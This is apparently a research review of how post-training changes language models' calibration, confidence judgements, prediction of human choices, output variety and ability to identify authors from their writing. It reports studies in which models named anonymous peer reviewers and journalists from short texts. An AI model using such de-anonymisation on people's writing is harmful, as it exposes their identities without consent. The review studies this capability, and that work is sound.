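In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI plotted calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, using the model's probability for each of the letters A to D. The expected calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. The two versions had nearly the same average score on OpenAI's multiple-choice exams, so a model's confidence can change a lot while its accuracy barely changes.

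Developers have rarely published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3. Most of the newer evidence therefore comes from open models.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six such models on MMLU. They also read the probabilities of the four letters, but separated the effect of the weights from that of the chat template. The table shows the ECE for the base model with a plain-text prompt, the chat model with the same prompt, and the chat model in its template. The last two columns show accuracy in per cent.

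| Model | ECE: base | ECE: chat, plain text | ECE: chat, template | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
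| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0 | 74.5 |

All six chat models are more accurate but worse calibrated than their base versions. On average, switching from base to chat weights raises the expected calibration error by 13.1 points, and adding the chat template raises it by another 2.7. The plain-text prompt contained no solved examples, so the base models' better calibration here does not depend on few-shot prompting. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test the base models with the chat template, so the 2.7 points describe its effect on chat models only.

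### From tokens to whole answers

When a question has lettered options, the answer is a single token, and pretraining directly sets token probabilities. Calibration on open questions is harder to explain, because a model can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and the pretraining objective doesn't directly score the combined probability of all these strings. Yet *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) finds that base models' combined probabilities are usually calibrated too, and proposes a reason.

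One way to measure a model's confidence is to sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, 10 mean Lyon and 5 mean Marseille, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. The model is *semantically calibrated* if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Now suppose that a model fails this test, and that on questions where its confidence is 70% it is right only 60% of the time. The part of its cross-entropy loss (the average of −log p that pretraining minimises) that depends on this confidence is

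−(0.6 · ln 0.7 + 0.4 · ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence on these questions to 60%, this would become

−(0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673

The correction multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so they sum to 1. The wordings of "Paris" keep their probabilities relative to each other, and so do the other answers, so the rest of the loss stays the same. A miscalibrated model could therefore predict text better without learning any new facts.

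Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, if and only if no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is less demanding than assuming that pretraining finds the best possible model, and earlier work had proved a weaker version of it, but it remains an assumption.

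Whether a correction is easy to learn depends on how the model can carry it out. A language model sets the probability of one token at a time, so it has to begin adjusting its confidence in "Paris" with the first token of the answer, before it has settled on any wording. For each possible next token, the required change is

new probability ∝ old probability × (1 − g + g · e^τ)

where g is the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if this token comes next, and τ sets the size and direction of the correction. Reducing confidence from 70% to 60% requires e^τ ≈ 0.64. If the answer begins with "Paris", g is 1 and the token's probability is multiplied by 0.64. If it begins with "Rome", g is 0 and the multiplier is 1. An opening such as "It" leaves the answer undecided, so with g at 0.7 the multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, "Rome" has gained and "Paris" has lost.

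To make this adjustment, the network needs an estimate of g at every step and its overall confidence at the start. It must be able to predict the answer it will give, whether or not that answer is right. This is easy for a question about the capital of France, but for a long calculation it may be impossible until the calculation is finished.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. For each model, they trained a small set of additional weights (a LoRA adapter) to predict the distribution of the model's 50 sampled answers directly from a school mathematics problem. The models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Predictions were poor mainly when the original answers involved written reasoning, because the adapter had to predict the final answers without first generating that reasoning.

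### Why written reasoning and rewards can break calibration

In their main experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K; OpenMathInstruct-2, a larger set of mostly competition-level mathematics problems; TriviaQA; and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were selected to be hard for GPT-4o. Every prompt contained five solved examples, whose answers were a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, a chain of reasoning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids sharp boundaries between bins.

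Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and their size and accuracy made no noticeable difference. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. Both versions received solved examples, so a lack of examples cannot explain the difference, although the chat models also received written format instructions.

Chain-of-thought reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics, because it made them underconfident. If 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the same answer and the rest make various mistakes, the model's confidence is 60%. On GSM8K, however, the most common answer was right on nearly every such question, so a user would lose little by trusting it. The chat models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned, but overconfident on harder mathematics problems. A base model therefore may not be well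 calibrated on tasks that need written reasoning, which include most of the tasks where it might compete with a modern chat model.

For preference training and reinforcement learning, the argument from cross-entropy no longer applies, because these methods optimise a different quantity. Suppose a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and these figures match the chances that each is right. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is

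0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

By always answering A, the model would raise this to 0.70. Its confidence would become 100% while its accuracy on such questions stayed at 70%. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this effect in RLHF but does not remove it. In the formula for the ideal outcome of RLHF, with β at 0.5 and a reward one point higher for A than for B, the probability of A rises from 70% to

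0.7 · e² / (0.7 · e² + 0.3) ≈ 94.5%

If the reward model favours A only because it sounds more plausible, A is still right just 70% of the time.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite 2025 work by Leng and others in which reward models scored confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they were correct. They also cite Xiao and others, who attribute the poorer calibration to "preference collapse", where training concentrates probability on the preferred answer at the expense of alternatives that may be right.

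The theory implies only that ordinary rewards do not train a model to stay calibrated, not that a model must lose its calibration whenever the objective changes. A reward that penalised wrong probabilities as cross-entropy does could preserve calibration.

### Which stage of post-training does the harm?

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy objective, so on this account it should harm calibration less than preference training does. Nakkiran and colleagues checked this on the Mistral-7B-v0.1 base model, a version of it with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

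Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions and measured its ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and subsequent reinforcement learning from ranked answers did not worsen it significantly further.

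The harm from instruction tuning seems to have depended on how varied the data was and how many passes the training made over it. Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that a GPT model had generated from 175 seed tasks, damaged calibration the most. OpenAssistant, a more varied set written by volunteers, did less harm when Zhu and colleagues used the same number of examples from each. One pass over the OpenAssistant data even improved calibration on MMLU. In almost all the experiments, calibration worsened with each additional pass.

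That looks like overfitting. A model trained on the same answers several times can keep lowering its loss on them by pushing their probabilities towards 1, even after its predictions on new text have started to get worse. Nakkiran and colleagues give a similar explanation for overconfident image classifiers, which developers often train past the point where the loss on new data is lowest. We can expect cross-entropy training to produce good calibration only on data like the training data, and only if training stops before the model overfits. Training three times on a narrow set of synthetic instructions does not meet those conditions for MMLU.

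The finding that reinforcement learning did no further harm is weaker. To save computation, Zhu and colleagues ran it with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of new ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA largely prevented the damage, and further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001. A LoRA run could therefore have left calibration unchanged whatever the training objective. Training on Alpaca had also already miscalibrated the model they started from.

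The two experiments also differ in what they measured and how the models were trained. Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of single tokens, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among whole answers. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model, while the Mistral models were trained with DPO. OpenAI's GPT-4 plots and the table of six open models cannot settle the question because they compare base models with finished chat models, which combines the effects of all the training stages.

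Supervised fine-tuning and preference training can probably both harm calibration. Fine-tuning does so when the data are narrow or the model sees them too often, and preference training does so because its objective rewards concentrating probability on fewer answers. The Mistral result, though it comes from a single model lineage, is stronger evidence for the claim about preference training than the LoRA result is against it. A better test would train all the weights at every stage, in several model families, and report both measures of confidence after each stage.

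### Judging an answer in the assistant's turn

Evaluators can also ask a model how confident it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this in three ways. They asked whether an answer was correct and read the probability of "true", asked for a percentage, and asked for one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". They asked about all four options of each MMLU question separately, so three out of four answers the model rated were wrong.

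The base models were better calibrated than the chat models with each method, but their advantage was clearest when the evaluator read a probability. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) for the probability of "true" was 0.10 for the base models and 0.29 for the chat models prompted in their chat template. For stated percentages, it was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the chat models. An evaluator who asks a base model to state its confidence therefore loses most of the benefit of its calibrated probabilities.

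Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then varied where the answer appeared in the conversation. They put it either in the assistant's turn, as if the chat model had just given it, or in the user's message along with the question. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence and the ECE were when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Method | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|
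| Probability of "true" | +15.8 | +9.8 |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 | +17.9 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 | +26.1 |

The effect also appeared with GPT-5.2, whose confidence was 7.6 to 22.2 points higher for answers in the assistant's turn. It was smaller on average, but still present, when the open models judged answers to GSM8K, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and point out that *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user, would have the opposite effect.

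On the multiple-choice questions, though, the evaluators inserted each of the four options themselves, so the bias depends on where an answer appears in the template, not on who produced it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it had reason to give. The wording may also contribute, since one version of the percentage question asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

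How much the chat format matters therefore depends on how an evaluator measures confidence. When the evaluator reads the probabilities of the answer letters, the format accounts for only 2.7 of the 15.8 points by which chat models are worse, and the rest comes from the weights. When the evaluator asks the model to judge an answer, moving that answer between the user and assistant turns can change the ECE by 10 to 26 points. Post-training is still the underlying cause, because it gives the two turns their different meanings.

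This also means an evaluator can reduce the error without training, by copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking how likely the answer is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this makes chat models nearly as well calibrated as base models, and sometimes better.

### Stated odds and reworded questions

A model can be well calibrated on a set of questions and still give poor probabilities in other contexts. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models short passages that state the odds of an event. In one, a person reaches blindly into a bag with 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the passage stops just before the colour. The probabilities should be about 49.7% for blue and 50.3% for red, but GPT-4o gave red 99.7%.

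All the chat models did badly, although the prompt told them to match the numbers. On the marble problems and a set of similar stories, a rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous option would have come closer to the right odds than any of the 12 models. Irrelevant details also influenced some models. GPT-4o mini often favoured the colour mentioned first in the passage, and Llama-3.1-8B often favoured the one mentioned second.

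These results fit the view that post-training makes probabilities too extreme. Lovering and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly a model spreads its probability. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The correct probabilities for the marble problems have an average entropy of 0.81 bits, and the chat versions had 0.50 bits less entropy than their base versions.

The base models were not reliable either. On the marble problems, they gave the two colours a combined probability of only 30–54%, because the sentence could continue in many other ways. Their relative preference for one colour therefore means less. That preference was also less accurate when one number was much more common in web text than the other. The correlation between this frequency difference and the size of the error ranged from 0.55 to 0.71 for the eight base models.

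Lovering and colleagues' findings are compatible with semantic calibration, because their study compares a model's probabilities with the odds in a passage, whereas ECE compares them with how often the model is right across many questions. A base model is pretrained to predict what people write next, and a writer who mentions 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones does not choose the outcome by drawing from a bag. A model could therefore match how often writers choose each color and still give the wrong odds for the marble.

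A related problem is that a language model may change its answer when a question is reworded, even if the meaning stays the same (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping from Meaning*). If a model always answers A to three versions of a question and B to three others, sampling 50 answers to any one version would suggest 100% confidence, but across all six versions each answer would appear only 50% of the time.

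Cox and colleagues split a model's uncertainty into two parts, the average variation among answers to a single wording and the variation between wordings. In the imagined case, all of the uncertainty comes from the wording. They had the model answer several paraphrases and pooled the results, which improved their measure of uncertainty, *AUROC*, on TriviaQA and another set of factual questions without reducing accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because it measures only how well confidence ranks answers, a model could do well on it and still be 20 points overconfident on every question.

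### Repairing a chat model's confidence

In 2023, Tian and others reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that the confidence chat models state in words or numbers is often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were far worse, with an average ECE of 0.61 compared with 0.22 for the probabilities of the answer letters. Much of this disagreement probably arises because Tian and others asked models about their own guesses, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about every option.

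Only one of the four options is right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The chat models' confidence added up to 198–315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and to 135–243% when they appeared in the user's turn. This is an average of at least 34% per option, although only 25% of the options were right. Stated confidence may still be useful for a model's preferred answer, but it needs to be checked on questions with known answers before an evaluator treats it as a probability.

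*Temperature scaling* adjusts the probabilities with the same formula as the sampling temperature T. The evaluator chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on a set of questions with known answers, then uses the same T for new questions. A T above 1 makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. The ranking of the options stays the same, so accuracy on multiple-choice questions does not change.

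However, a single temperature cannot correct every pattern of overconfidence. In the earlier example, preference training raised the probability of an answer from 70% to 94.5%, which a temperature of about 3.4 reverses. The same training would also raise a probability of 90% to 98.5%, and one of 55% to 90%. That temperature would lower the first to 78%, which is too low, and the second to 66%, which is still too high. Temperature scaling works best if post-training has multiplied all the log-odds by a similar factor, but in this example the training added a constant to them.

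Developers can also change the training. Leng and others adjusted the reward model so that it would stop giving higher scores to confident answers regardless of their quality. Xiao and others proposed *calibration-aware fine-tuning*, which explicitly trains the model to match its confidence to its accuracy. Both approaches require access to the weights and a new training run. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest ways to prevent miscalibration, such as using more varied instruction data and training fewer weights.

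Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Luo and others that uses a base model's confidence to help calibrate its chat version, without needing to know any correct answers. The base model is therefore useful even to people who will only use the chat version, provided the developer has released both.

### Why a calibrated model can still be wrong

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated if the right answers are evenly spread over the letters, but its accuracy is no better than chance. Zhu and colleagues found nearly this pattern in Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. On MMLU, all eight models were only slightly better than random guessing. Yet the ECE fell steadily with size, as the larger models spread their probabilities more evenly and so matched their low accuracy more closely.

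The *Brier score* captures differences that ECE misses. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in an answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two models each get 70% of questions right. One always gives a confidence of 70%. The other gives 100% on 60% of the questions, all of which it gets right, and 25% on the rest, a quarter of which it gets right. Both have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.075. Lower is better, and the second model scores lower because its confidence separates the answers that are right from those a user should check. On the six open models, the Brier score was also worse after post-training, so their higher accuracy did not make up for their poorer calibration.

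Base models can also be confidently wrong about things that many people get wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory does not predict good calibration on TruthfulQA, because a test built from popular misconceptions does not reflect the training data as a whole. After post-training, GPT-4 was much more accurate on TruthfulQA but worse calibrated on MMLU, so an improvement in one does not imply an improvement in the other.

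In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and others argue that some errors follow from good pretraining. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, cannot be inferred from patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by replying "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but it would then predict its training text less well, because that text mostly gives dates. A calibrated base model instead spreads its probability over many plausible dates, so almost any date it samples is wrong.

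Post-training could teach a model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and others think that it often fails to do so because of how evaluators score benchmarks. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note, most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and others propose penalising confident errors instead. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, a model with confidence p should answer only if

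p − (1 − p) · c > 0, that is, p > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 75%. A calibrated model that is 70% confident would abstain and score zero. A model that is right just as often but is 94.5% confident would answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question.

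## What can base models infer about people and authors that chat models do not show?

A calibrated base model often spreads its probability over several answers because people with different knowledge, habits and opinions could have written the next words. It has to use whatever the text reveals about its writer to predict those words well. Post-training mostly rewards the answers of one character, a helpful assistant. Base models predict people's choices in experiments and long games better than chat models do, and their output is more varied. They can sometimes name the author of a passage, but so can recent chat models, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of the two versions.

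### Many writers or one assistant

A good predictor of text behaves as if it averaged over everyone who might be writing:

p(next words | text) = Σ p(writer | text) · p(next words | text, writer)

Suppose 70% of the participants in a word-recognition experiment are careful and make errors 2% of the time, while the other 30% are hasty and make errors 30% of the time. The best estimate of a new participant's error rate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 10.4%. If this participant then makes three errors in the first ten answers, the chance that they are hasty rises above 99%, and the estimated chance of an error on the next answer rises to almost 30%. A model that always answered as a careful assistant would still make errors only about 2% of the time.

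### Predicting participants in experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predict real participants' responses. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response. In one example, the participant has to press E for an English word and R for anything else. They correctly press R for "bunkpunk", but also press R for "seaplane". The model has to predict the mistake as well as the correct answer.

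The measure is the average negative log-likelihood of the participants' responses, the loss that pretraining minimises, computed only on those responses. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B did best, with a loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−1.557 ≈ 21% per response.

To compare a base model with its post-trained version, Binz and colleagues used Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in units of the data's own spread:

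d = (average loss of post-trained model − average loss of base model) / standard deviation of the losses

A positive d means that post-training made the predictions worse. Averaged across experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which developers have trained further to process images. The base model did better in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, although the base models kept improving.

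These effects are small by a common convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small, and at a d of 0.11 the two sets of losses overlap almost completely. But much of the spread in the losses comes from responses that are hard for any model to predict, and small differences add up over a session. If the standard deviation of the losses were 1, a d of 0.11 would make each response about 10% less probable under the post-trained model, and a session of 100 responses about 60,000 times less probable.

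The prompt format does not explain the gap. Binz and colleagues gave all models the plain transcript in their main comparison, because even the chat models predicted better without their chat template, especially those in the Qwen3 family. However, the method takes probabilities directly from the transcript, so the reasoning models could not write out their reasoning before each prediction.

Post-training changes which response a model gives the highest probability. Binz and colleagues found that it also lowered accuracy in experiments with a fixed set of choices. If post-trained models did worse only because their probabilities were too extreme, as they often are on factual questions, they would still usually favour the response that people choose most often, so their accuracy should stay the same or improve. The gap between base and post-trained models was largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics,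 the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that training a model to reason correctly overwrites what it had learned about people's shortcuts and biases.

Telling a model about the participant hardly helped. Binz and colleagues put an invented interview before the transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was no larger in studies of how behaviour changes with age. This casts doubt on the popular practice of giving a model a persona to simulate a particular person. However, the transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, which probably reveal more about the next response than the person's age does, so a persona could be more useful where a model has no such history.

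Further training can also improve these predictions. Centaur is a language model that researchers fine-tuned to predict human responses, using Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted responses better than the model it was fine-tuned from, by an average of d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). That is about twice the typical loss from ordinary post-training, though the estimate is imprecise. The loss therefore comes from what developers usually train models to do, and changing a base model's weights does not make it unavoidable.

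### Games with and without a history

If base models do better because they infer what kind of person they are predicting, their advantage should grow as the text reveals more about that person. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found this pattern when they compared 120 pairs of base and chat models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds. In one of them, a bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value each round.

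The evaluators read the probability the model assigned to each permitted decision and correlated it with what the person did. The table shows how many pairs the base model won and how many the chat model won, after Shapira and colleagues removed pairs that were unsuitable for a given game. They also tested two kinds of one-off decision. In matrix games, each player chooses one of two actions, and the payoffs depend on the combination.

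| Decisions | Base model better | Chat model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may be lying | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choosing between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The change also appears within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, the chat model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model led 82 to 4. People who play repeatedly reward cooperation, retaliate and learn whom to trust, so their earlier moves are good evidence of their later ones.

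Shapira and colleagues tested base and chat models with both plain text and the chat template. In each format, base models won about five times as often as chat models, so the weights account for most of the difference. The base models still depended on how the prompt ended. Each prompt ended with an unfinished line of structured data where the decision belonged. When the team replaced this line with looser wording, the base models' total probability for the permitted decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%.

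Counting wins doesn't show how large the gaps are. Many of the 120 pairs are also closely related to one another, so the study's very small p-values overstate the certainty. But the gaps are not trivial. In bargaining, the median base model with at least 14 billion weights had a correlation with human decisions that was 0.36 higher than its chat version's.

Shapira and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing how people act from how they ought to act. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the one-off matrix games, the chat models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62, so a shift towards equilibrium play improved the predictions. In longer games, people depart further from the equilibrium, and the same shift makes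 the predictions worse.

The lottery result appears to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every type of experiment, including risky choices. But Shapira and colleagues compared a model's probability with the share of people who chose each lottery, and gave the model no earlier choices. In Psych-201, the model predicts one person's next choice from a long record of that person's earlier ones. Plečko and colleagues' survey questions, on which chat models did slightly better, concerned groups, like the lottery test. Chat models may be worse at adapting to a particular person without being worse at estimating what the average person does.

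### Recognising an author

A model shows most clearly that it has inferred who is writing when it names them. According to the LessWrong post *Truesight*, Janus and Gwern, two online commentators on language models, use "truesight" to mean a model's ability to infer unstated facts about an author from a text.

The early reports were about GPT-4's base model. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, reportedly tried to use it as a writing assistant. The model generated a conversation about his draft in which the assistant repeatedly named him as the author. A fairly well-known Haskell programmer gave the model two paragraphs of a draft blog post. After about two rounds, it generated a link to the repository that held her draft, with her name in it.

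In 2026, Understanding AI reported that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had recognised the publication's journalist Timothy B. Lee from 143 words of a recent piece. The model dates from 2024, so it could not have memorised the piece. It imitated Lee's writing poorly when asked to continue the article, which suggests that recognising a writer takes less knowledge than imitating one.

Chat models can also identify an author from their writing when someone asks. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (April 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from unpublished text, including writing from her school days and pieces in genres in which she had never published. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), a friend got the same result on another computer, and so did Piper through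 the programming interface (API) without any identifying context. ChatGPT named her only some of the time.

### What a controlled test needs

Anecdotes like these show that a model can sometimes recognise a writer, but not how often. People are more likely to report a striking success than a wrong guess, and those who try are often prolific writers. A proper test needs text that the model cannot have seen with the author's name attached, either because nobody published it or because it appeared after training. It also has to define the possible answers, because a blind guess is right 5% of the time with a list of 20 names but almost never without a list. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, the model named Olli Järviniemi about half the time from a couple of short messages, and it easily picked him from a list of about 20 Finns.

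The test also needs a base rate, meaning how often the model gives a name when someone else wrote the text. Suppose a model names a certain columnist for 90% of her texts and for 2% of other people's. If she wrote one in every hundred texts in the test, only

0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 31%

of the texts that it attributes to her are really hers. If evaluators tested only her own writing, they would see a 90% success rate and miss the false alarms.

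In *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested attribution with fixed lists of candidates, without asking the model for a name. A language model first rewrites every text in a neutral style. The evaluator then builds a prompt with one example, which pairs a candidate's original text with its neutral version, and ends the prompt with the neutral version of the disputed text. The score is the log-probability of the disputed text's actual wording, and the candidate whose examples make that wording most probable counts as the author.

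On one set of fan fiction, this method was right 72% of the time with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 89% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On company emails it was right only 21–24% of the time, and larger models did no better. For deciding whether two texts had the same author, the method worked much better than asking models of similar size directly. So, at least in small models, the probabilities contain information about authorship that written answers do not show. However, the study did not compare base and chat versions.

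### More than half of 15,000 anonymous reviews

The largest test so far uses chat models and no candidate list. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public. One member of the team had access as a former conference organiser and ran this part of the study alone, with ethics approval. The models had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing.

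Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. The average reviewer had written fewer than five of the reviews, so a model that always gave the same name would almost never be right.

A model might name a specialist just because few people work on the topic. Desai and colleagues tested this with 34 recent papers on language processing, counting an answer as correct if it included any of the paper's authors. Opus 5.5 was right for 76% of the papers when it had the full text. They also asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. Its answers included an author for 53% of the papers when it had only the title and abstract, and for 12% when it had only five keywords. The questions differ, so the comparison is not exact, and an abstract contains some of the authors'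 own prose. Still, knowledge of the field seems to explain a good part of the result, but not all of it.

The models mostly recognise people whose writing was probably in their training data. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how familiar it was with each reviewer's name, on a scale from 0 to 3. It identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. It also did better on longer texts, correctly attributing 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, so successes with 125 or 143 words are unusual.

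The Claude models tended to be underconfident. On the study's public texts, Fable 5.2 gave an average confidence of 17% but was right 27% of the time. When it stated at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, so its confidence still helps identify correct answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident. It reported the highest average confidence of the five models but did very poorly on every kind of text.

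These results show that post-training does not always remove a model's ability to recognise authors. They do not show whether it weakens that ability, because all five models were chat models. The closest thing to evidence of a loss is an informal report in a LessWrong thread, *Claude doesn't know who you are*. Claude Opus 4.8 often refused to guess and never identified the original poster, although Opus 4.7 had done so with similar prompts. Some commenters suspected that Anthropic had trained the model not to answer, while one blamed a general decline in its abilities. Another said that Opus 4.8 sometimes identified him from his writing and sometimes failed.

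How often a model answers can also depend on how the user accesses it. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 on 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through the coding tool Claude Code, but for only 14 through the API. A failure to answer in one product is therefore weak evidence about what the weights contain.

A commenter in the thread proposed a direct test. The evaluator would give DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model a blog post followed by "Posted by", then ask the chat version who wrote the same post. To correct for how famous each candidate is, the evaluator could score a name by

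log p(name | this text) − average of log p(name | other people's texts)

A few posts with their real bylines would make a suitable few-shot prompt, and both versions should get them.

### Less variety after post-training

Chat models can recognise each other's writing too. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It found, for instance, that GPT texts were full of hedges and aphorisms and that Claude stories tended to end quietly. A base model has no such default voice because its style depends on the document it is continuing.

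*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) measured this loss of variety by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 with Meta's own chat version and with three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe, at 8 and 70 billion weights. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the chat models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their answers were much closer to uniform. By a standard measure, the chat models' answers were roughly ten times as far from uniform, or more.

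Training that makes probabilities more extreme can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If a base model gives 7 a probability of 14% and each of the other ten numbers 8.6%, raising all the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them would increase the probability of 7 to 41%. This effect cannot fully explain the bias, because West and Potts still found the bias after adjusting the sampling temperature to compensate for the effect.

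When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the chat models used each number about equally often, some more evenly than the base model. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeats, which a truly random process produces only 0.15% of the time. The base models most often produced three repeats, as did a real random-number generator.

Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors and a version of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played to beat its most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

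| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
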